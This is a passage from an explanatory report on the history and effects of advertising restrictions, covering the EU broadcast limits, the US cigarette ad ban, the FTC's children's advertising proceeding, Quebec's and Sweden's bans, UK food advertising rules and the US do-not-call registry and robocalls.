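Under the new rule, the evening counts as a single period of 360 minutes, so the 20% limit still allows 72 minutes of advertising. But the channel may now show 20 of those minutes between 8 and 9 if it shows no more than 52 in the other five hours, an average of just over 10 minutes an hour.

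The number of advertising minutes stays the same, but people see more advertising. Suppose two million people watch between 8 and 9 and one million watch in each of the other hours. The old schedule produces (12 × 2) + (60 × 1) = 84 million viewer-minutes of advertising. The new one produces (20 × 2) + (52 × 1) = 92 million, almost 10% more. Ness Edwards predicted this crowding in 1954, and a cap averaged over a whole evening does not prevent it. The new EU rule sets no limit after midnight.

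The European Union's rule also excludes sponsorship announcements, product placement and a broadcaster's trailers for its own programmes from the 20% limit. A channel that has reached the limit can therefore still earn money by putting a sponsor's car in a drama, where national law permits it.

*Directive (EU) 2018/1808* (2018) cites "changing market realities" in its full title as the reason for revising the European Union's rules. Broadcasters were competing for advertisers with online services that faced no comparable cap. ACT (2025), a trade body for commercial broadcasters, notes that the law still treats live television most strictly, on-demand services more flexibly and video-sharing platforms most lightly, and expected a review due in 2026 to focus on these differences. Rival media can support a restriction, as British newspapers did in the 1920s, but rivals exempt from it also give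 the covered firms a good argument for relaxing it.

### The cigarette advertising ban

In 1970 Congress took away an established part of American broadcasters' income by banning cigarette advertising on radio and television from 2 January 1971. The ban came decades after stations began carrying such advertising, but before they depended heavily on it. Cigarette companies were spending about $200 million a year on television, roughly 7% of that industry's revenue, and the share was even smaller in radio.

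The tobacco companies had a reason to accept the ban. The FCC's Fairness Doctrine required stations to present contrasting views on controversial public questions, and in 1967 the Commission applied it to cigarette advertising (letter reprinted in Kahn 1984, *Documents of American Broadcasting*). Stations that carried the advertisements now had to give time, often for free, to messages about the dangers of smoking. In practice they showed roughly one such message for every three cigarette advertisements. Cigarettes smoked per adult fell from about 4,280 in 1967 to just under 4,000 in 1970.

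No cigarette company wanted to stop advertising on television by itself and lose customers to its competitors, but an agreement to stop together might have broken antitrust law. In July 1969 Joseph Cullman of Philip Morris told a Senate subcommittee that the companies were willing to stop broadcast advertising if Congress protected them from antitrust action. The broadcasters, who stood to lose the money, wanted to phase the advertising out over several years, but the cigarette companies, which would normally have been their strongest ally, had already offered to stop. Some radio companies later challenged the ban in court and lost.

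The ban ended broadcast cigarette commercials, but the companies moved much of the money into newspapers, magazines and billboards. Their total spending on advertising and promotion fell from about $360 million in 1970 to $250 million in 1971, according to the Federal Trade Commission. By 1975 it had risen to about $490 million, roughly the same as in 1970 after adjusting for inflation.

Stations no longer had to broadcast the anti-smoking messages and showed far fewer of them. Cigarette consumption per adult rose to about 4,150 in 1973, then began a long decline. The timing suggests that the messages had discouraged smoking more than the commercials had encouraged it, but prices, incomes and news about health were changing too. National totals are not enough to separate these influences, or to show how much people would have smoked if both the commercials and the messages had stayed on the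 air.

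## What happened when governments restricted television advertising to children?

In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency that acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed a ban on all television advertising to children too young to understand it. Congress removed much of the plan's legal basis in 1980, and the FTC abandoned it the following year. In 1990 Congress capped advertising minutes in children's programmes, a weaker rule that many broadcasters supported. Quebec and Sweden banned advertising to children, and both bans have survived, but neither government could keep out commercials broadcast from elsewhere.

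### The proposal of 1978

Campaigners had asked the FTC for less. According to *The FTC and Children's Advertising*, an article from the time, Action for Children's Television wanted a ban on candy commercials aimed at children, and the Center for Science in the Public Interest wanted the same for high-sugar snacks. The FTC's staff responded with a 346-page report and a much broader plan. Beales (2004), in *Advertising to Kids and the FTC*, sets out its three main parts:

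1. No television advertising of any product to audiences with a significant share of children too young to understand its selling purpose. The staff at first took this to mean children under eight.
2. No television advertising of the foods that posed the most serious risk to teeth to audiences with a significant share of older children, aged 8 to 11.
3. Advertising of other sugary foods to these older children only if the advertisers also paid for health or nutrition messages.

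The last part resembled the anti-smoking messages of the late 1960s, except that the advertisers would have to pay for them.

The law lets the FTC act only against practices that are unfair or deceptive. Westen (2006), who ran the proceeding, explains the deception argument in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*. The FTC's precedents treated leaving out an important fact as deceptive. For example, an actor who recommends a product in a white coat and stethoscope misleads viewers who take him for a doctor. By the same reasoning, a commercial deceives a small child who does not know that someone is trying to sell them something.

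Unfairness was a broader idea than deception, because an advertisement could be unfair without misleading anyone if it was oppressive or caused consumers substantial injury. MacLeod, Brunins and Kertesz, in *Three Rules and a Constitution*, trace the idea to the FTC's 1964 rule on cigarette warnings, in which the agency wrote its own definition of an unfair practice, which the Supreme Court accepted in 1972. The FTC needed this theory most for the older children, who knew they were watching a commercial but, in the staff's view, could not weigh the pleasure of a sweet against tooth decay years later.

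Mnookin and Foote (1980), in *The "kid vid" crusade*, criticised the FTC for relying mainly on unfairness, which had few legal precedents, when deception was a well-established standard with clearer limits. Westen remembers deception as a key legal basis of the plan, and the FTC officially alleged both. But Mnookin and Foote were right about the risk of relying on unfairness, because Congress later stopped the FTC from using that theory.

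### What young children understood

Children aged 2 to 11 watched about 25 hours of television a week and saw at least 20,000 commercials a year, about 7,000 of them for sugary products. Psychologists told the FTC that children of three to five often thought the characters were real and lived inside the television set. Slightly older children said they could tell a commercial from a programme, but when pressed, some said the difference was that the commercial was funnier. Westen recalls one psychologist's account of a very young child who understood a cereal advertisement to mean that Tony the Tiger was a friend who loved the child and recommended Sugar Frosted Flakes so that the child would grow up big and strong.

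The FTC then collected more than 60,000 pages of written comments and 6,000 pages of testimony. In their final report, in March 1981, the staff concluded that children of six and under could not understand or evaluate the persuasive purpose of advertising. This age was lower than their first estimate, but they found that the evidence still supported their central claim.

The claims about sugar had weaker support. The staff found little evidence that television advertising made children eat more sugary food, and the evidence on children's attitudes to nutrition was inconclusive. Tooth decay also depends on how often people eat a food and how long it sticks to their teeth, and dental researchers had no agreed way to rank individual foods by risk. Beales points out that a ban based on the risk of decay might have stopped advertisements for raisins while allowing those for fizzy drinks.

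Even the stronger finding was open to dispute, because a child who misunderstands a commercial may not be harmed if a parent does the shopping. Westen replies that companies would hardly spend billions on advertising to children if parents made all the decisions, and that deceiving a child is wrong whether or not a parent is there to correct it.

### "A great national nanny"

On 1 March 1978, shortly after the staff report came out and almost two months before the FTC published its formal notice, a *Washington Post* editorial called the proposal "a preposterous intervention that would turn the agency into a great national nanny". Michael Pertschuk, the FTC's chairman, had expected most politicians to avoid siding with "junk food" advertisers against families. In his lecture *Stoning the National Nanny* (Pertschuk, 1981), he argues that the editorial destroyed this political protection by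 making the FTC look like the threat to parents. The editorial did more damage because it came from a liberal newspaper that usually supported the agency.

The affected industries organised quickly. Tom Boggs, a Washington lawyer and Democratic fundraiser, coordinated 32 companies and associations. The *Washington Star* reported that they had raised $16 million to fight the proposal, which Westen says equalled a quarter of the FTC's budget. The opponents included makers of cereal, sugar, candy and toys, as well as broadcasters and the farmers who grew wheat for cereals. Cigarette companies did not advertise to children on television, but they joined because they expected to be the FTC's next target.

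Advertising to children probably provided less than a tenth of American television's revenue, so this would have been an early restriction in terms of how much broadcasters depended on the money. But broadcasters' dependence doesn't explain most of the opposition. Cereal companies stood to lose sales, and cigarette companies feared a precedent. Restricting a source of revenue before the industry receiving it becomes dependent does little to weaken lobbying by the companies that provide it.

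Advertisers also tried to have Pertschuk removed from the case. In May 1978 three advertising associations and the toy manufacturers' association asked him to step aside, saying that a speech to Action for Children's Television and other public statements showed he had already made up his mind. He refused, so they sued, and a district judge disqualified him that November. The D.C. Circuit appeals court reversed the order in *Association of National Advertisers, Inc., et al. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980). It held that an official writing a general rule must step aside only if there is clear and convincing evidence of "an unalterably closed mind". Pertschuk withdrew anyway so that the proceeding would look fair, which left only four commissioners to vote.

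### Congress steps in

Pertschuk admits he had neglected Congress. In March 1979 he testified before the House subcommittee that controlled the FTC's budget. Joseph Early, a Massachusetts Democrat he had assumed was friendly, asked what the agency had ever done for the citizens of Worcester, and walked out while Pertschuk was still looking for an answer. Pertschuk later learned that Boggs had already visited Early.

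By then the dispute had spread well beyond advertising to children. Funeral directors, life insurers, used-car dealers and the Sunkist fruit cooperative all wanted Congress to stop FTC action against them, and the Senate Commerce Committee held seven days of hearings for aggrieved businesses. In April 1980 President Carter told the leading negotiators from both houses that he would veto a bill that crippled the agency, and they gave up several of their demands. But Congress also let the FTC's funding lapse, and the agency's lawyers boxed up their case files when it briefly shut down around the beginning of May.

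Carter signed the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act on 28 May. Senator Robert Packwood, a Republican who had tried to save the children's proceeding, told reporters that the bill would produce "a generation of kids with rotten teeth". Kintner, Smith and Goldston (1980) explain in *The Effect of the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980* that the law suspended the proceeding until the FTC published the text of a specific rule, which had to be based on deception. The FTC could not begin any new advertising rule on grounds of unfairness until the end of September 1982, although it could still bring cases against individual advertisers. The Act also let the two houses of Congress veto any new FTC rule within 90 days.

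The proceeding could legally continue but had little political support. In March 1981 the staff recommended closing it, and the commissioners agreed that autumn. By then President Reagan had chosen a new chairman, James C. Miller III, although the *Annual Report of the Federal Trade Commission* (1981) still lists Pertschuk as a commissioner.

### Was it the lobbying or the proposal?

Beales mostly blames the FTC. He was a staff economist there in 1978, when he analysed children's exposure to local television advertising (reprinted in FTC 2007), and by 2004 he headed its consumer protection bureau. He thinks Congress was reacting more to a grossly overreaching plan than to skilful lobbying. He argues that the FTC does well when it deals with things parents cannot control, such as a toy that does less than its commercial shows, but that parents can refuse to buy a sugary cereal.

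Pertschuk's own evidence partly supports him. An advertising lobbyist told Pertschuk, in disbelief, that the *Post*'s attack had come "not from our guys but from their guy". But concern about overreach in children's advertising cannot explain why Congress also restricted FTC investigations of insurance companies. The proposal gave the lobbyists an unusually good argument, which they used for many other industries.

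Westen regrets putting all the measures into one proceeding, because this united opponents who might otherwise have stayed out. The FTC's funeral rule offers some support for his view. It required little more than honesty and a price list, and its opponents were small local firms with few allies. The House voted two to one to block it, but after bad publicity Congress allowed it to continue. The coalition against the children's rule had lobbied to leave the funeral rule alone, fearing that an attack on it would discredit the whole bill.

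The proposed ban also had a practical flaw that political skill could not have fixed. Because the FTC's case concerned very young children, it had to identify advertising that reached them without banning much of what older people watched. The staff tried defining the ban by the share of a programme's viewers who were aged two to six. At a threshold of 30%, it would cover a single network programme, the widely admired *Captain Kangaroo*. At 20%, it would cover 24 programmes, most of them on weekend mornings, when young children did only 13% of their viewing, and up to four-fifths of a covered programme's audience could be older than six.

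The staff also could not solve the problem by banning advertisements "aimed at" young children, because the same cartoons and toys appealed to older children. Westen says that the most popular programme among young children was *I Love Lucy*, a comedy for the whole family.

Another difficulty was that advertising paid for children's programmes. A ban based on audience share would have taken the most money from the programmes that were best at attracting young children. Westen privately thought that the FCC, which licensed stations, could require them to provide such programmes without advertising. But the FTC could not promise this on the FCC's behalf, so it had no replacement funding to offer.

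Westen concludes that the FTC ended the proceeding mainly for political reasons, though the substantive problems were serious. Politics probably does explain the timing, since a friendlier Congress might have let the staff keep looking for a workable rule. But after three years they had not found one.

### The caps of 1990

After the FCC dropped its guidelines in 1984, advertising in children's programmes increased. *Children's Television* (1989), the record of a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing on a bill to restore limits, includes a survey by Action for Children's Television. An independent Boston station was carrying up to 14 minutes of commercials an hour in its weekday cartoons. On the national networks, the maximum in weekend children's programmes had risen from 9½ minutes an hour to 11. Edward Markey, who chaired the hearing and in 2026 introduced the bill against showing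 minors advertisements in chatbots, noted that adults saw no more than eight minutes of commercials an hour in the evening.

The bill proposed limiting advertising to 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays. President Reagan had refused to sign an identical bill in 1988, but President George H. W. Bush let this one become law without his signature in October 1990, as the Children's Television Act. The Act also required the FCC to consider, when renewing a station's licence, whether the station had served children's educational needs.

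These caps required only small cuts in advertising time. The Boston station would lose two of its 14 minutes, or about 14%, and a network at 11 minutes would lose less than 5%. Revenue could fall by less than that if ad prices rose. Companies could keep advertising any cereal or toy, so the manufacturers who had financed the campaign against the FTC had much less reason to oppose the caps.

Many stations had already followed similar limits under the industry code that ended in 1982. William Castleman, speaking for the independent stations, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the proposed limits were acceptable and nearly identical to the old ones. The independents would have preferred an antitrust exemption letting broadcasters write their own code again, but they were willing to support the bill. They took this position even though children's programmes were an important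 source of income for most of them and, according to Castleman, the average independent UHF station had recently lost $1.6 million in a year. The larger National Association of Broadcasters disliked such laws in principle, but after long negotiations it decided not to oppose the 1988 bill.

Castleman complained that the 1989 bill left out cable channels, which competed for the same children, but the final Act covered them. The Act also didn't require anyone to establish which viewers were too young to understand a commercial, which the FTC had failed to do. From January 1992, the FCC applied the caps to programmes made mainly for children aged 12 and under.

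In the late 1990s, about a quarter of the stations applying to renew their licences admitted exceeding the advertising limits at least once. The largest penalties came in 2004, when Viacom agreed to pay $1 million because its children's channel, Nickelodeon, had broken the rules about 600 times in roughly a year, and Disney agreed to pay $500,000 over breaches by its ABC Family channel. These were small sums for companies of that size, though the breaches also made up little of what the channels broadcast.

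The caps left a large loophole for programmes based on toys. *Abandoned in the Wasteland*, a book review in The New Republic, describes many children's shows of the 1980s as in effect full-length commercials. Under the FCC's rules, a half-hour cartoon about a line of toys counts as advertising only if a commercial for those toys appears during it. The whole programme then counts, which puts the station far over the limit. In 2022 the FCC proposed fining Sinclair, a large station owner, more than $2.6 million for showing a Hot Wheels commercial during a Hot Wheels programme. A toy company can avoid this by advertising during a different show.

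FTC staff found that children saw fewer paid advertisements and fewer minutes of advertising in 2004 than in 1977, although they saw more promotions for other programmes. Children aged 2 to 11 still saw 25,600 television advertisements in 2004, of which 18,300 were paid. The comparison cannot show how much the caps contributed to the decline, because children's viewing habits and the number of channels also changed.

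### Quebec's ban and the Irwin Toy judgment

Quebec's ban on commercial advertising directed at children under 13 took effect in April 1980, while the US Congress was still arguing over the FTC. The province had had commercial television for about twenty years, but advertising to children provided only a small part of the industry's income.

The Quebec law handles mixed audiences differently. To decide whether an advertisement is directed at children, officials and judges consider the product, how the advertisement presents it, and when and where it appears. An advertisement with a cartoon tiger selling sweets during a children's programme is plainly illegal, but a company may still advertise the same sweets to parents. This test leaves some cases in doubt, but it does not depend on audience figures alone. The higher age limit also helps, because the ban covers both five-year-olds and ten-year-olds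 watching the same cartoon, whereas the FTC had to separate them.

Irwin Toy, a Toronto manufacturer, challenged the law as a violation of free expression. It won in Quebec's Court of Appeal in 1986, but the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban by three votes to two in *Irwin Toy v. Quebec* (1989). The majority agreed that advertising is expression and that the ban restricted it, but found the restriction justified by the importance of protecting a group so easy to manipulate. They relied partly on the FTC staff's 1981 report, which had not led to a rule in the United States.

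The evidence was weaker for children between seven and twelve. The majority held that when social scientists disagree, a legislature may draw a reasonable line and need not choose the least ambitious way to protect children. The two dissenting judges thought the province had not shown enough harm to justify a complete ban. American courts test advertising restrictions differently, so a similar law might not survive in the United States.

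The best-known study of the ban's effects is *Fast-Food Consumption and the Ban on Advertising Targeting Children* (Dhar and Baylis, 2011). It used household spending surveys from 1984 to 1992 to make three comparisons at once: households with and without children, French-speaking and English-speaking households, and Quebec and neighbouring Ontario. French-speaking children in Quebec mostly watched local channels, which had to obey the ban, while English-speaking children could watch American ones. If the ban reduced fast-food purchases, the reduction should appear mainly among French-speaking families with children in Quebec.

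Dhar and Baylis found that the ban made affected households about 13% less likely to buy fast food in a given week. Households that did buy it spent about as much as before. Dhar and Baylis estimated that the ban reduced total fast-food spending by $88 million a year.

The triple comparison removes differences common to all French speakers, all families with children or everybody in Quebec, but not those specific to French-speaking Quebec families with children, such as how often they eat at home. The surveys began four years after the 1980 ban, so they cannot show whether the gap existed before it. They also recorded what households bought, which is a poor measure of children's overall diet or weight. The study is good evidence that the ban reduced fast-food purchases, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

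An earlier study by Goldberg (1990), *A Quasi-Experiment Assessing the Effectiveness of TV Advertising Directed to Children*, supports the explanation. In Montreal, English-speaking children watched more American commercial television than French-speaking children. They also recognised more of the toys on sale and had more children's cereals at home. These differences are also a measure of how much advertising got past the ban, because Quebec could control its own stations but not the American ones, which children who understood English could easily watch.

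### Sweden's ban at the start of commercial television

Sweden acted earlier in the life of the industry. A 1991 law banned television advertising designed to attract the attention of children under 12, as well as commercial breaks during, immediately before or immediately after children's programmes. The public broadcaster carried no commercials, and TV4, the first commercial channel available through ordinary aerials, only became available that way in 1992. Swedish broadcasters therefore had almost no revenue from such advertising to defend, and the ban is still in force.

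Sweden's ban had a gap from the start, because another channel, TV3, had been broadcasting to Scandinavia by satellite from London since the end of 1987. In 1993 the publisher De Agostini advertised a children's magazine about dinosaurs on both channels, and the Swedish consumer ombudsman went to court. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that, under the 1989 directive, Sweden could not apply its ban to programmes broadcast from another member country.

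TV4 had to obey the ban, but its competitor TV3, which broadcast to the same children from London, did not. Language protected Sweden less than it protected Quebec, because TV3 made programmes for Scandinavian viewers. By acting early, Sweden had avoided a fight with its own broadcasters, but it had no power over foreign ones. It later argued for tighter limits across the European Union, without success.

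### Britain's restrictions on less healthy food

Britain has restricted advertising to children by product instead of banning all of it. From 2007 Ofcom phased out advertisements for food high in fat, salt or sugar during children's programmes and others that attracted a high proportion of children. Ofcom estimated that children saw 37% less of this advertising in 2009 than in 2005.

*Effect of Restrictions on Television Food Advertising to Children on Exposure to Advertisements for 'Less Healthy' Foods* (Adams et al., 2012) reported a less encouraging result. It compared a week of advertising in one region before the rules with a week after them. Broadcasters had largely complied, but unhealthy food made up about the same share of the advertising that children saw as before. This finding concerns the share of advertisements and the earlier one their number, so both may be correct. Children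 watch a good deal of family television in the evening, as the FTC's staff had found thirty years earlier.

Parliament approved a broader restriction in 2022. It forbids television advertisements for less healthy food and drink before 9 p.m. and paid online advertisements for them at any hour. Because the television rule depends on the time of day, no one has to decide which programmes are for children. Companies with fewer than 250 employees are exempt.

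The government postponed the rules three times, from January 2023 to January 2024, then to October 2025, and finally to 5 January 2026, when they took effect. Ministers attributed the first two delays mainly to the cost of living and the industry's need for time to prepare. The third delay concerned brand advertising. The advertising regulator had warned that a commercial might break the law without showing a specific product, if viewers would associate the brand with unhealthy food. Food companies and broadcasters objected, and the government used the extra months to write an explicit exemption for brand advertising. In return, the industry agreed to follow the restrictions voluntarily from October 2025.

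Under the exemption, a fast-food chain can still advertise its name, logo and characters in the early evening, as long as the advertisement does not identify a less healthy product. A famous company loses little by leaving out the product, but a new competitor needs to show people what it sells. Food companies can also move their advertising spending to billboards, which the rules do not cover.

Eleven months is too short to detect a change in children's weight, and the voluntary start in October 2025 makes it harder to compare sales before and after January. The government expected the restrictions to remove 7.2 billion calories a year from the diets of about 14 million children, which is roughly 500 calories a year per child, or less than two a day. The effect would be larger than this average for the children who see the most advertising. The government made the forecast before it exempted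 brands.

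## Did do-not-call lists and telemarketing bans work?

Since 2003, Americans have been able to refuse most sales calls by putting their phone number on a national list. Lawful companies largely obeyed it, and people who signed up reported far fewer calls. Internet calling then let illegal callers ring the same numbers cheaply from anywhere in the world. Germany instead requires companies to get a person's consent before making a sales call. Britain has banned most cold calls about pensions since 2019.

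### From company lists to a national registry

Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act in 1991. *Telemarketing*, a report for Congress (Riehl, 2003), describes the rules that the FCC made under it. Companies could no longer play recorded sales messages to private homes or fax advertisements unless they had consent or an existing business relationship. Live sales calls remained legal between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m., but each company had to keep a list of people who asked it to stop calling and honor each request for ten years.

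The Act also allowed the FCC to create one national list. In 1992 the FCC decided not to, because of concerns about the cost, the difficulty of keeping the list accurate and the privacy of people with unlisted numbers.

Do-not-call lists kept by individual companies failed. A household had to ask each firm separately to stop calling, and could do so only after that firm had called. Regulators also found that telemarketers often ignored these requests, according to *Mainstream Marketing Services, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2004), the Tenth Circuit's ruling on the national do-not-call registry. The number of telemarketing calls rose fivefold between 1991 and 2003.

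The FTC announced a national registry in December 2002, and the FCC adopted matching rules in June 2003. The registry needed both agencies because the FTC has no power over banks or telephone companies (Welborn 2004, *Regulation of the Telemarketing Industry*). Consumers register a number for free. Companies download the registered numbers by area code and delete them from their calling lists, originally every three months and now at least every 31 days. The first five area codes are free. Since October 2026, each additional area code has cost $85 a year, and access to the whole country has cost $23,425 (Rijo 2026, *Telemarketers face $85 per area code*).

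The US do-not-call list is an opt-out rule with large exemptions. Charities, political campaigns and pollsters may still call registered numbers. A company may also call if it has the person's written permission, has received an inquiry from them in the past three months, or has sold them something in the past 18 months. Past customers can tell the company to stop calling. The FTC's *Biennial Report to Congress* (2025) notes that many people don't know about the exemption for past customers and think such calls are illegal.

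### The week in September 2003

The Direct Marketing Association, which represented companies that sell by post, phone and internet, said at a hearing that calls to consumers produced $106 billion of sales a year (Senate Commerce Committee, *The Do-Not-Call Registry*, 2014). The often-quoted total of $720 billion for all telemarketing was mostly sales to businesses.

The American Teleservices Association, the call centres' trade body, told the same hearing that the registry would destroy 2 million jobs. The association put the industry's workforce at 6.5 million, but that included people who only answered calls.

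These firms varied widely in how much they depended on telemarketing. Call centres that only rang households earned all their money from it, so the restriction came after they already depended on it. The banks, phone companies and retailers that hired them could also advertise by post or on television, and calls to strangers probably brought in a small share of revenue for most of these companies.

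Both associations sued in January 2003, and their cases came to a head days before the registry was due to take effect on 1 October:

- On Tuesday 23 September, a federal judge in Oklahoma ruled that Congress had given the power to create a registry to the FCC and not to the FTC.
- On Thursday 25 September, the House voted 412 to 8 and the Senate 95 to 0 to give the FTC that power. The same day, a judge in Colorado blocked the registry on a different ground, that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by exempting charities.
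- On Friday 26 September, the Tenth Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the FCC's matching rules.
- On Monday 29 September, President George W. Bush signed the new law.

The FCC began enforcing its rules on 1 October as planned. The appeals court lifted the Colorado judge's order a week later, which let the FTC begin enforcement too.

### Why such a large industry lost so heavily

Registering for the do-not-call list took a minute and reduced the calls to one's own phone, so people had no reason to leave the campaigning to others. Olson's theory of lobbying depends on their doing so. It would otherwise seem to favour the telemarketers, who had a great deal at stake while each household suffered only a nuisance. Registration also gave Congress a running count of supporters. More than 50 million numbers were on the list by the end of September, and Senator George Allen pointed out that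 neither candidate had received that many votes in the 2000 presidential election.

Telemarketers were also unusually disliked. *Marketing Privacy* (2003), a law review article, cites a poll that ranked telemarketing the fourth-worst idea of the twentieth century. Senator John McCain opened the hearing by saying his wife had received six sales calls the previous evening, four of them during dinner. The industry also could not argue, as broadcasters had, that its revenue paid for something the public enjoyed for free.

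The registry also avoided the "national nanny" criticism that had defeated the FTC's plan to restrict children's advertising, because each household could choose whether to join.

The telemarketers were in an awkward position, because it is hard to defend a right to call people who have said they won't buy. The Direct Marketing Association had run a voluntary do-not-call list since 1985, with 8 million numbers on it, and it told senators that its members wanted to respect people's wishes even as it fought the registry in court.

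Lobbying affected what the rule covered. According to the FTC's *The Status of the National Do Not Call Registry* (2003), the agency added the exemption for calls to existing customers to meet the industry's concerns. This protected the most valuable calls made by banks and phone companies, so the firms that called strangers had fewer powerful allies in fighting the rule. The registry also exempted political campaigns, so the politicians who voted for it did not restrict their own calls.

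### The commercial speech test

American courts protect advertising less strongly than political speech. The Supreme Court set out the test for restrictions on it in *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about a ban on advertising by electricity companies. The test has four steps:

1. The speech must concern a lawful activity and not be misleading. Otherwise the Constitution does not protect it.
2. The government must have a substantial interest in restricting it.
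3. The restriction must directly advance that interest.
4. The restriction must not be more extensive than necessary. Later cases relaxed this to a "reasonable fit", so the government need not choose the mildest measure available.

Nobody disputed that protecting privacy at home and preventing fraud were substantial interests. The Colorado judge had objected to the exemption for charities because their calls disturb people at home as much as commercial calls do. The judge relied on a 1993 case in which Cincinnati had tried to tidy its pavements by banning newsracks for commercial leaflets but not for newspapers, which removed 62 of at least 1,500 racks.

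The Tenth Circuit reversed this decision in February 2004. It held that a government may deal with part of a problem as long as the part is large enough to matter, and used the telemarketers' own figures to show that it was. They estimated that the average consumer had been getting 2.64 sales calls a week, or about 137 a year. For the numbers already registered, that came to

50 million × 137 = 6.85 billion calls a year

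The exemptions would let some calls through, but the court thought the do-not-call registry would plainly block a great many. It also accepted that commercial callers caused more trouble than charities. Congress had found that most complaints were about sales calls, and the FTC reasoned that a charity has more reason to avoid offending people because it wants to win them over to its cause.

On the fourth step, the court relied on the fact that each household decides for itself whether to join the registry. In 1970 the Supreme Court had upheld a law that let people stop a company from mailing them sexual advertisements, on the principle that nobody has a right to send unwanted material into another person's home. The judges in the registry case called the registry "opt-in" because households choose to join it, although such a rule is usually called opt-out.

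The result was uncertain at the time. Rodney Smolla, a law school dean, had warned the Senate Commerce Committee that the Colorado ruling was consistent with recent Supreme Court decisions and might well survive appeal. He suggested letting households block every kind of unsolicited call, including political ones. The appeals court expressly left open whether such a list would be constitutional, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the telemarketers' appeal. The appeals court's reasoning about the home and personal choice would give only partial support to a ban on advertisements in AI assistants.

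### Did the calls stop?

People registered more than 10 million phone numbers in the registry's first four days and nearly 52 million by the end of September 2003. The registry held 258.5 million numbers by September 2025. The number of people registered is unclear because one person can register several numbers, and disconnected numbers stay on the list until a phone company reassigns them.

Calls to registered numbers fell sharply at first. In a Harris Interactive poll in January 2004, 92% of people who had registered said they were getting fewer sales calls, and 25% said they had received none. Another early survey found that calls to registered households had dropped from about 30 a month to six. The figure of 30 looks too high, because the industry estimated 2.64 calls a week, or about 11 a month. People who registered may have been getting more calls than average, or they may have overestimated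 from memory. Still, it is hard to explain why so many people reported such a large drop within months of the rule unless the rule contributed to it.

The association's forecast of 2 million lost jobs was badly wrong. It was about five times the number of telemarketers, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics put at roughly 400,000 in the early 2000s, both before and after the registry opened. That count excludes customer service staff and insurance agents who also make sales calls, so it does not capture all the jobs that could have been lost. The number of telemarketers has since fallen a long way, but automation and overseas call centres would have reduced it anyway.

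Some of the calls moved to people who had not registered. In *Privacy and Marketing Externalities*, Goh, Hui and Png compared local markets by how many people had registered by the end of August 2003, the group that telemarketers had to stop calling on 1 October. Where this first wave was 1% larger, later registrations were 3.1% higher. Hui (2014) explains in *Should we set up do not call for person-to-person calls?* that the registry separated people who hated sales calls from those who might buy. The people who had not registered were now better prospects, so telemarketers called them more often, and some of them then registered too.

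The study inferred these extra calls from registrations rather than counting them. People might also register because their neighbours do, but the study tested for this and other explanations and rejected them. If its conclusion is right, the opt-out rule made things worse for people who had not registered. The rule may also have saved telemarketers money by sparing them calls to people who would never buy.

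### How illegal callers took over

In 2003, making robocalls (automated calls that play a recorded message) on a large scale required expensive equipment that was complicated to run, a member of the Senate Aging Committee (2017) recalled at a hearing. Internet calling removed that obstacle, so a caller anywhere in the world could send millions of recorded messages for almost nothing. Callers could also "spoof" the caller ID, making a call appear to come from a number near the recipient's home.

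Most of these calls were already illegal. The 1991 Act restricted recorded sales calls to homes, and in 2008 the FTC banned nearly all of them without written permission, according to FTC (2017) testimony. Complaints about robocalls still rose from about 63,000 a month in late 2009 to more than 375,000 a month in fiscal 2017.

The registry probably did not cause this increase, because internet calling would have made fraud cheaper anyway. But the registry could stop only companies that checked it. A legitimate business has an address, a reputation and money to lose. In 2017 a court ordered Dish Network, a satellite television company, to pay $280 million over tens of millions of illegal calls, and the company later settled for $210 million. A fraudster abroad using a false number risks much less. So the remaining sales calls came increasingly from sellers who ignored the law and were more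 likely to be dishonest in other ways.

Regulators have responded by pursuing the companies that carry the calls. A 2019 law led the FCC to require phone companies to verify caller ID on internet networks, though older equipment still strips out the verification. The FCC has also cut off more than 1,300 phone companies that broke its rules. The FTC has sued internet phone companies, but in March 2024 a judge dismissed one case under Section 230, a law that shields online services from liability for what their users say. In November 2026 the FCC voted to deny several Chinese telecom firms direct access to American phone numbers (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*).

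Do-not-call complaints fell from 5.0 million in fiscal 2021 to 2.1 million in fiscal 2024, then rose to 2.6 million in fiscal 2025, according to the FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025). Robocalls accounted for 1.6 million of the 2025 complaints, 46% more than the year before. Live callers accounted for another 800,000, and the most common subject was debt reduction.

These figures are a better measure of annoyance than of the number of calls. The FTC does not verify the complaints, and people may stop complaining because their phones block the calls or because they have given up. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) gives a monthly estimate of the number of calls, but the company sells call-blocking software and counts calls that people want, such as appointment reminders.

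### Court decisions in 2025 and 2026

Lawful sellers had got round the rules by obtaining consent. A person who asks for an insurance quote on a comparison website may tick a box agreeing to calls from its "partners", which can number in the hundreds. In 2023 the FCC required consent for automated sales calls to name one seller at a time. In *Insurance Marketing Coalition v. FCC*, the Eleventh Circuit appeals court struck down this requirement in January 2025, days before it was due to take effect. The court held that the 1991 Act requires only "prior express consent", and that the FCC could not demand more than those words ordinarily mean.

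That June, the Supreme Court further weakened the FCC's position in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, a case about faxed advertisements. It held, six to three, that trial judges hearing lawsuits under the Act need not follow the FCC's interpretation of it. The Act lets people sue over repeated "telephone calls" to registered numbers. The FCC had long treated text messages as calls, but judges soon disagreed with one another on this point, with some ruling that they are not.

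In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit held in *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control* that spoken consent is enough for prerecorded sales calls, although the FCC had required written consent since 2013. The FTC's separate rule still requires written consent, but private lawsuits mostly rely on the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991.

The registry has survived, but these decisions show that when rules depend on an agency's reading of an old law, a court can remove the details that stop companies from evading them.

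### Germany's opt-in rule

Germany restricted sales calls much earlier in the industry's development. In 1970 its Federal Court of Justice ruled that calling people at home to advertise was unfair competition unless they had agreed to it. Few German companies sold by phone at the time, so hardly any depended on the revenue. Parliament later wrote the rule into statute. It added fines of up to €50,000 in 2009 and raised the maximum to €300,000 in 2013.

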